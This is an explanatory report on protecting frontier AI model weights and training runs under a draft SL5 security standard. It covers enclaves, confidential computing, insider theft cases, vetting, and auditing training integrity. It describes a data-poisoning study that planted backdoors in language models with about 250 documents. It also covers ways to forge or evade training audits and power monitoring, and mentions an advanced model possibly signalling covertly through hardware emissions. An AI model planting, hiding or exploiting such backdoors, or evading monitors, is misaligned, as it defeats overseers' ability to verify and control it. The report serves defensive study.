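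Thiergart and colleagues accept that training of this kind may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest a speculative alternative in which sites do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and exchange their corrections once a day on physical drives. A 90-day run would have about 90 exchanges. Nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained normally.

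A developer could avoid the problem by training at one very large site, if it can find enough power and chips in one place. Otherwise the decision depends on whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that they can, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for evidence. If the links proved strong enough, the draft could allow faster connections between enclaves. A developer planning its data centres now has to guess whether it will.

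### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary" controls that limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. It described most of its new security measures as established practice elsewhere, but called these controls more unusual and experimental. Anthropic hoped to turn the large size of the weights into an advantage for the defender, which is also the reasoning behind the SL5 cap.

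The two designs rely on detection to different degrees. In Anthropic's version, unusual traffic alerts the security systems, which can then block it. The company expected its limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before somebody noticed. The SL5 cap is meant to hold even if nobody notices. Anthropic also reported a more immediate benefit. To set any limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

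Anthropic has not published a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how strong its current limits on outgoing data are. The company listed these limits among ten controls in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is' commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so readers do not know whether the limits on outgoing data have a serious exception. Keeping such details from attackers is sensible, but an auditor would need to see them before relying on the control.

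The limits are also becoming harder to apply everywhere. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, and ai.rud.is reports that the company calls their uneven security a growing problem. If any site that holds the weights has a loose limit, a thief can target it.

In 2025 Anthropic said that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks. Its view of how soon this could happen has since changed more than once. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted such networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also postponed the first phase of its work on them from May to the end of September to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements.

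By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and run workloads in it to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". But the prototype lacked equally strong physical security, and Anthropic did not publish how much productivity it lost, which would help other developers estimate how much they would lose under SL5.

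In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is preparing for 2028 or 2029. If both timelines are right, the first models that need this protection could be without it for a year or more.

### Confidential computing and attestation

An enclave keeps most people away from the weights, but someone who controls a machine inside it might still copy them. Although developers already encrypt weights in storage and while sending them over a network, a chip normally has to decrypt them to do a calculation, which exposes them to copying. Confidential computing can reduce this risk by having the chip set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read.

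This matters most when a developer rents computers from another company. The cloud provider's staff run the machines, and the developer would rather not have to trust all of them. With confidential computing, the developer can keep its weights locked until the chip provides an attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and software. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want for accelerators, the process would go roughly as follows.

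1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the accelerator. The host (the ordinary computer that the accelerator is attached to) cannot read this key.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. It also records measurements of that firmware, such as hashes.
3. The accelerator signs the measurements with a protected key and sends them to the developer.
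4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurements match approved firmware. If both checks pass, the developer sends the encrypted weights and lets the chip unlock them.
5. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and does the calculation. It encrypts anything that has to leave before it lets the host read that memory again.

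Frontier models are too large for one accelerator, so the chips that share a model also have to check one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange. Otherwise somebody could read that data by tapping the cables between the chips.

Attestation gives the developer good evidence of which firmware a chip is running. An auditor could also use it to tie a test result to a particular model. But the firmware may contain an undiscovered flaw, and a chip running flawed firmware can still produce a valid attestation. Attestation also depends on how well the manufacturer guards its signing keys.

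### What current accelerators lack

Today's accelerators provide only part of this design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor. A weakness in that processor could therefore expose weights on the accelerator. Under the draft's design, the accelerator would control its own memory even if the host were compromised. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way, so the idea is technically possible, but Ascend-CC is far from a product that developers can buy in large numbers.

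Checking each piece of code separately is not enough, because approved operations that are harmless on their own may leak data when a compromised host runs them in an unexpected order. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The firmware could accept only approved sequences. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and check those thoroughly. They could do this without waiting for chip makers, though it may mean more engineering work.

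Physical access is the most serious gap for a developer worried about attacks by states. Makers of commercial chips generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers used physical access to defeat attestation on commercial processors. A valid attestation is therefore weaker evidence when an attacker could have handled the hardware. Under the draft, accelerators should detect tampering and be able to erase their secrets in response, in addition to being kept in guarded buildings.

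Developers cannot add most of these features to chips they already own, because the manufacturer has to include them in the design. Under the draft, developers should test a sample of new chips on arrival to confirm that they keep the host out and reject unsigned firmware. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be on sale in time.

Even the existing features are hard to use at scale. *AI Security Priorities* describes joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring confidential computing to models that serve customers. Most such work concerns running finished models. Training has received less attention, although its intermediate checkpoints and private datasets also need protection. Manufacturers have no common format for attestations, so checking several kinds of chip takes more work.

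Confidential computing can also prevent the developer's own security staff from looking inside the protected area, which makes it harder to monitor what happens there or investigate a suspected breach. The developer has to decide in advance which logs the protected software will produce, because adding them after an incident may be too late.

### The secure weight module

Even a well-run system of this kind depends on dozens of components, and a serious flaw in any of them could expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* therefore also proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the calculations that use them. It would have no operating system and could not run general-purpose programs. A user could send a prompt and receive an answer, but the hardware would allow almost no other communication with the weights.

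Banks and other companies already keep cryptographic keys in similar sealed devices. A device for a frontier model would be much harder to build because it would need nearly a full AI accelerator inside the seal. In the proposed design, the manufacturer or developer writes the weights once into one part of the memory, and prompts and answers use another part. Fixed pathways connect the two, and a separate monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything outside its short list of permitted operations. Since the device is simpler than an ordinary accelerator, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work.

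A device that can only answer prompts cannot train the model. It would also prevent researchers from studying the weights directly, which some auditors will want to do. A developer would probably still need a weight enclave for training and direct study, and could use the modules for finished models. The modules would not stop distillation either. The designers could reduce that risk by having the device return less information with each answer or add a little noise, but they do not yet have a general solution.

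The module does not exist yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance strong enough for state attackers needs 18 months to four years of development, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Engineers also have to build the special accelerator, find a way to update the firmware without breaking attestation, and keep the slowdown below a target of about 10%. The complete module is "likely several years away" from production, so a developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 cannot count on having it.

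## Securing buildings, hardware and staff

Software protections for weights can fail if someone tampers with the hardware or if a person with access is dishonest. Someone who can open a server might remove a drive or tap a cable without triggering any software control, and a trusted employee may already have the access needed to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore devote much of the SL5 draft to buildings, staff and suppliers.

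### Rooms built like those for classified material

US intelligence agencies keep some of their most sensitive material in sealed rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which must meet a government directive, ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues apply parts of that directive to AI companies. They call a room that meets their rules a Red Zone and require every computer on the air-gapped network to be in one.

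The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open. It also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment.

Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use changes slightly as they work. A capable spy can sometimes use either to learn what a machine is processing. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and special conditioning of its power supply. Racks that hold protected weights get a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) across a wide range of frequencies. This layer might also stop an advanced AI model from using its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly. Thiergart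 and colleagues are not sure that racks need the full 100 decibels.

People enter through a small chamber between two interlocking doors. They have to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors detect anyone following them in. Inside, alarms cover the entry points and detect movement. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall full of running servers seems closer to the first case. An intruder might still pull out a drive in under five minutes, so the developer also has to encrypt its drives.

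Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only staff with the highest of the developer's five clearances may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including staff one level below and repair technicians, needs an escort with that clearance throughout the visit, and the developer logs what they do.

This rule may be too strict to work as written. The draft describes the top clearance as being for custodians of weights, but many engineers who never touch the weights would work on the wider network, which is also inside Red Zones. If the rule is read literally, each of them would need either that clearance or an escort at their desk. If the company gave them all the top clearance, its holders would no longer be a small, carefully checked group.

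An auditor should also ask who certified the rooms. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager does so, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Until someone independent has inspected the rooms, perhaps at short notice, the certificate is only the developer's own claim. The auditor also needs to know which parts of ICD 705 the company applied, because the draft lets a company worried only about theft of weights and keys follow fewer rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or theft of research ideas.

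### Five sensitivity levels for staff

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. The company reviews the levels once a year and whenever a job changes significantly.

| Level | Vetting | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form, checked against sources that a private company may lawfully use | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
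| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and with referees | Give notice of travel and accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the vetting more often at higher levels, from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring also increases, from periodic criminal record checks and account audits at the two lowest levels to SenL-5, where the company closely watches how people use the most restricted systems. A team from security, legal and human resources reviews warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

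### Checking hardware and the companies that supply it

An attacker who altered a chip in the factory could bypass every other protection in the building. The draft therefore requires a developer to keep an inventory of its suppliers, recording what each one provides and how critical it is. The developer must also assess suppliers continuously and buy from approved manufacturers. Its contracts must include security requirements that bind subcontractors, and it must look into those subcontractors' suppliers.

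Staff inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. They can X-ray a part, analyse its materials and test it electrically to find counterfeits or signs of tampering. The draft requires tests on only a sample of chips, which may miss a targeted attack. If one chip in 1,000 has been altered, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including an altered one. The developer would have to test about 3,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%, and the tests would still have to detect the alteration.

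Using several suppliers reduces the damage that any one of them can do, but few companies make the most powerful AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers that cannot diversify to compensate with other safeguards. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip manufacturing, which private companies can use only with government cooperation.

Many developers also rent data centres, so another company employs the guards and technicians. The draft's rules would still apply to the site, and the landlord's technicians would therefore need vetting or an escort. A developer has the most power to demand this before it signs the lease. It should also secure its auditor's right to inspect the site and see the landlord's records, because otherwise the auditor may be limited to the developer's own paperwork. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far to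 separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression systems, which could matter in a building with several tenants.

### Linwei Ding and the limits of logging

Staff at a company that rents out data centres can also learn a great deal about the machines its customers use. Google rents parts of its AI data centres to other companies, which train their own models there. Linwei Ding, an engineer Google hired in 2019, worked on the software that runs those data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

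The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The prosecutors' description of the stolen secrets does not include model weights.

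Google already had several of the controls that the SL5 draft recommends. It gave access to these secrets only to staff who needed them, including Ding. It also logged file transfers, compared the locations of badge scans and logins, and banned outside work that competed with its business. Ding nevertheless agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google about either.

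In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

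Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody spotted it in them at the time. Prosecutors said that Ding had copied the material into a different format before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding downloaded the secrets to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the signed statement. If Google had searched the full history on 8 December, it might have found the earlier uploads before that download.

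Google's door records were wrong too. On three days in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, and Google discovered this only when it checked camera footage. An auditor who relied on badge records alone would have concluded that Ding was in the building. The entry chambers in the SL5 draft should make this harder, because a badge is not enough to get through them.

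In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit China's government (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

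Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The case is strong evidence that insiders steal from AI companies, but the court's ruling makes it weak evidence of spying for a state.

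Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half, so a careful insider with a state's help could probably do better.

A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding either. If a page holds about 3,000 bytes of plain text, 14,000 pages would pass through a cap of 100 kilobytes per second in about seven minutes. Because documents are far smaller than weights, companies have to protect documents mainly by limiting access and detecting unusual behaviour.

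### Other insider cases

Before Ding, another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme and received an 18-month prison sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

Companies that work on military technology have the same problem. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a research and development company in the Los Angeles area, transferred more than 3,600 files from the company. The stolen secrets included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, which the company had developed for the US government. The Department of Justice reports that Gong received 46 months in prison.

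These cases show that one employee with ordinary access can take thousands of files. They include only people who were caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common insider theft is.

### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but doubt that private vetting can meet the threat they describe. An employer can check a candidate's references and criminal record but usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the candidate, which a government might know.

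AI companies cannot obtain government clearances for their staff on their own. According to RAND, a person needs a government agency to sponsor them and a job that requires access to classified information. Most work on a commercial AI model does not require that access. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could take on classified contracts, arrange for the government to share information, or seek a new law. Companies also have no settled way to run equivalent checks on foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices.

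In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that this help could also ease a legal problem in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. An employer there that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report, which would be awkward if the report covered possible links to foreign spies. The government could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation about access.

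That arrangement would create a different fairness problem, because a candidate might lose a job over a secret recommendation that neither the candidate nor the employer can check. The employer would need a way to appeal, and someone with the right clearance would have to review the evidence.

Government involvement could also shut out people whom the companies need. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

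Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct. Under its proposal, most staff would need only basic screening, while the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous checks. A company can do much of this screening without the government.

*AI Security Priorities* recommends vetting adapted to AI work, but does not list it among its ten most important recommendations. Nevo wants a national programme for reaching SL5 to cover staff and buildings as well as technology.

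The Ding case is a stronger argument for better private vetting than for government clearances. Ding pitched a start-up to investors at a conference and spent about five months in China during the upload period. Google could have learned about both without secret intelligence. Under the SL5 draft, even an employee at the lowest level would have been due for re-vetting at least once during the 19 months, though Ding might have lied on the form.

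Government help matters much more when a foreign state recruits someone who has no suspicious job or public connection to it. Private vetting can therefore do much to help a developer stop criminals and ordinary insiders. It is probably not enough for SL5 protection, and an auditor should be sceptical of a developer that claims SL5 but relies on private vetting alone.

### Privacy and openness

Close monitoring may drive away good staff or make them afraid to speak freely. Auditors need employees to tell them about problems that the records do not show, but an engineer who thinks the security team reads every message may not mention a failed safety test.

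The SL5 draft reproduces guidance from NIST, which notes that some insider crimes follow signs of discontent, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, and that personnel records can help companies notice these signs. But an employee who keeps complaining about weak safety testing may show the same signs. NIST acknowledges that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

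False alarms are another drawback of monitoring staff. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on nuclear sites, explains that insider threats are hard to detect because the signs are subtle and there is little data to learn from. It suggests that AI could help by monitoring several systems around the clock. But suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its system wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each year. About 50 innocent people would come under suspicion that year, even if the system also caught the thief.

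Supporters of monitoring can reply that the draft reserves the most intensive kind for people with the most sensitive access, who know about it before they accept the job. A company can also watch what people do with protected files without reading their private messages or scoring their attitudes. Google could have looked for the useful warning signs in Ding's case (large uploads, undisclosed outside jobs and a false badge record) without knowing what he thought of the company.

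Developers could reduce the remaining harm by giving staff a channel to auditors that the security team does not monitor. Someone might use that channel to leak secrets, so the auditor would have to protect what it receives. The security team could also require evidence of unusual access or transfers before investigating anyone, so that criticism of the company is never sufficient grounds for an investigation.

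## Showing that a training run was not tampered with

Guarded buildings and vetted staff make it harder to interfere with a training run, but an auditor needs evidence from the run itself to show that nobody did. How good that evidence has to be depends on who might have cheated. The developer's records are useful if the suspect is an intruder who could not change them, but much less useful if the developer may be misdescribing its own run, because it could have written false records from the start.

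The SL5 draft mainly addresses intruders, while research on proofs of training usually assumes that whoever did the training might lie. In a proof of training, a developer records its run so that others can check it.

### From raw data to final weights

An intruder could interfere at any stage of training, from data preparation to fine-tuning. Before a run, the developer gathers and filters data and decides the order in which to use it. At each step of the run, the training code takes a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. Settings such as the learning rate control the size of the adjustments. After the main run, the developer usually fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples.

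| Part of the run | What an intruder could do | Safeguard | Record for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Add, remove or reorder documents | Hold outside data in an isolated area and screen it | Hashes of the data and a list of which detector screened it |
| Code | Change how the model learns or what the logs record | Run only reviewed and signed programs | Signatures, reviews and a log of what ran |
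| Settings | Change the learning rate or skip steps | Agree and sign the settings before the run | The signed settings and any approved changes |
| Checkpoints | Alter or swap a saved copy before training resumes | Sign each checkpoint and verify it before loading | A chain of signed hashes and a log of who opened each file |
| Fine-tuning | Add examples or run an extra round of training | Apply the same rules to every later run | A signed record for each new model and an account of computing use |

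Under the SL5 draft, all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated detectors look for content meant to manipulate a model, and people review what the detectors flag. Thiergart and colleagues also want the developer to record which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescreen old data when detectors improve. An auditor could use this record to see how much of the training data had been checked only by outdated detectors. However, a document that the detectors miss may never reach a human reviewer.

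Code signing depends on reviewers catching harmful changes, and the draft warns that malicious code may contain text designed to mislead AI reviewers. An auditor should therefore ask whether people also reviewed the code that controlled the run and wrote its logs.

The developer can commit to the training settings before training starts. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning. The client and the company doing the training first agree on the starting model, the data and the settings. The company then puts a fingerprint of this specification into the record of every step, so it cannot later claim that they had agreed on something else.

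To resume a run from a checkpoint, the training code needs the weights, the optimiser state (running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment), the state of the random number generator and the current position in the data. A change to any of the last three can alter the course of training even though the weights look normal. The developer should therefore hash and sign the whole checkpoint, and include the previous checkpoint's hash in each new record. If the training system verifies the signature before loading a checkpoint, it will reject one that somebody has swapped.

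The signing key should be in hardware that the training machines cannot read. Even then, an intruder who controls those machines might get the hardware to sign an altered checkpoint. Training may also have gone wrong before anyone signed the checkpoint. Access logs can help investigators identify who could have caused this, though the Linwei Ding case shows that someone also has to review them.

Fine-tuning is easier to overlook because a company may do it many times, across different teams. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that does the training itself and issues a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model, with a hash of each. An engineer submits the job but does not write the record, so one dishonest employee would find it harder to falsify. The platform is a proof of concept for models that work on tables and images, so a developer would have to build its own version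 for a frontier model.

### The October 2025 poisoning study

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models seemed safer because that share of their training data would be an enormous amount of text.

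In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all, including repeats and some small models with more or less than the standard amount of data.

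The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the backdoor raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

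The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model behaved much as usual.

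Corrupting a frontier model might take more than 250 documents, because the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's best and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

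The study gives auditors a good reason to distrust assurances that a certain percentage of a dataset is clean. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a 260-billion-token dataset that was 99.99% clean could still contain about 15,000 of them.

### Why detectors still miss poisoned data

A detector has to find a small number of poisoned documents without flagging too many harmless ones. If every document in the 260-billion-token dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would send about 155,000 harmless documents to human reviewers. Reading those at one minute each would take almost 2,600 hours. Frontier developers train on much more data.

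The detector also has to recognise a poisoned document without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Gibberish is fairly easy to spot, but a page that pushes a model towards a subtle behaviour may look like any other page. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers taught a model responses to certain prompts without including those prompts in its training data. For that reason, they warn against relying on filtering alone.

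Testing the finished model may not reveal the backdoor either. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run thousands of tests and see only normal behaviour. Attackers can also design material to get past detectors, so the SL5 draft asks developers to invest in research on better detectors.

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders do have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then study both the data and the model for as long as it likes. To use it, the developer has to keep the exact training data. If it deletes or changes the data after the run, a better detector in 2028 will not help anyone investigate a model from 2026.

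### Proof-of-Learning and its refutation

Even perfect data screening would not show that the developer used the screened data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check this. They wanted to let a company prove that it had trained a model, for example in an ownership dispute.

The company saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings and which data it used in each batch. To check the record, a verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next and compares its result with that next copy. The two rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the verifier accepts small differences. To save money, the verifier repeats only some intervals, such as those with the largest changes in the weights. Jia and colleagues argued that creating a false record would cost at least as much as training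 the model honestly.

Other researchers soon disputed this, although their attack worked only under certain settings. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then showed more generally that someone could produce a false record with less computation than training requires. Nobody knows exactly how much two honest runs should differ, so the verifier's tolerance leaves room for cheating. Having the final weights may also make it easier to invent a history for them, and nobody has proved otherwise. The paper concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

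Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried a test that needs less computation. A model tends to fit data unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says came immediately before it. This can expose a developer that skipped a large part of the declared data, but it is a poor way to find a few hundred extra documents. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), earlier research has shown that tests based on a finished model cannot reliably determine whether a particular record was in its training data.

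### Replaying training in 2026

More recent methods still repeat parts of the training, but they deal better with rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so it may get slightly different answers for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small errors accumulate. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed these differences altogether. The team, from the company Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip and feeds in the data in the same sequence however many machines take part.

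They used this software to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. They published all its pretraining data and code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit of the result matches. Replaying the whole run would be impractical for one person, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

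The main run took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. The team estimates that reproducible training, not counting hashing, costs about five times as much as ordinary training. With hashing on, as it was for the released model, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than the roughly 1.14 million for ordinary software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing it on the GPUs. Even so, few frontier developers would accept a fivefold increase in the cost of their largest run.

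In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept small differences but measure them more carefully. They first repeat honest training on different GPUs to learn how much the gradients (the calculated directions for adjusting the weights) normally vary. A verifier later replays random parts of the real run and rejects any part whose gradients differ by more than that. The method added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. In one test, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

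The method caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, while Proof-of-Learning and two other older methods each failed at least once against an attacker who adapted to them. But it has no mathematical guarantee against changes small enough to look like normal variation. It also depends on the initial measurements being taken honestly and on an honest majority in the checking committee. Su and colleagues leave out attacks on the optimiser state, which a developer also has to protect in a checkpoint. They designed the method for post-training existing models, so its low overhead may not carry over to a frontier model's main training run.

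In *ReplayAudit*, the company seals its records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to replay, so it cannot alter only the records it knows the auditor will check. In separate experiments, Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They also calculated how easily a random check can miss false steps. If an auditor picks 10 steps from a 200-step run, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% when the run contains one, about 23% when it contains five and about 41% when it contains ten. To have a 90% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to pick 180 of the 200.

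Larger runs need a smaller fraction of their steps checked if the attacker has to alter many steps. In a long run, the chance of finding at least one altered step is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of steps altered and n is the number of random checks. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and 250 undeclared documents each affect a different one. Checking 100 steps would give a 22% chance of finding at least one of the documents, and checking about 1,200, or 1.2% of the run, would give a 95% chance. If the run cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, replaying those 1,200 steps would cost nearly $1 million, plus the cost of repeating earlier steps to reach them.

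Looking for suspicious steps can shorten an audit, but not always. Xia and colleagues focused their checks on steps where the model's error or the size of its weight changes looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the cheating consisted of skipped updates, few of the false steps looked unusual, and the approach took 38% longer than purely random checks.

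No form of replay can show that the declared data is safe. If an attacker poisoned a website before the developer copied it, the developer will hash the poisoned page, train on it and declare it honestly, and the replay will still match.

### Cryptographic proofs

Replay requires the verifier to see the weights and the data, which a frontier developer may not allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it carried out every training step correctly.

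This is still far too slow for a frontier model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that an earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image model. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it is a long and often random process in which every step depends on what came before (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

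Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well a model scores on test texts. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

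This would let an auditor confirm a score without receiving the weights. It does not show how the developer trained the model, and a backdoor would not affect the score unless the test texts triggered it. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, so the auditor would need separate evidence that the copy behaves like the model in use.

### Accounting for computing use

A developer can keep a perfect record of one run and still hide another. To look for hidden runs, an auditor can compare the developer's total computing use with the work it has declared. If the developer's chips ran for a total of 10 million chip-hours in a quarter and the declared work accounts for only 8 million, the developer has to explain the other 2 million.

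The developer's own usage logs may be enough to find an intruder's unauthorised run. Independent measurements would be better for an auditor who distrusts the developer. Researchers have worked on such measurements mainly for international agreements, where one country would want to check another's data centres.

One approach is to measure a data centre's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best hiding strategy concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs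 over a full day. In small training experiments, the strategy also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

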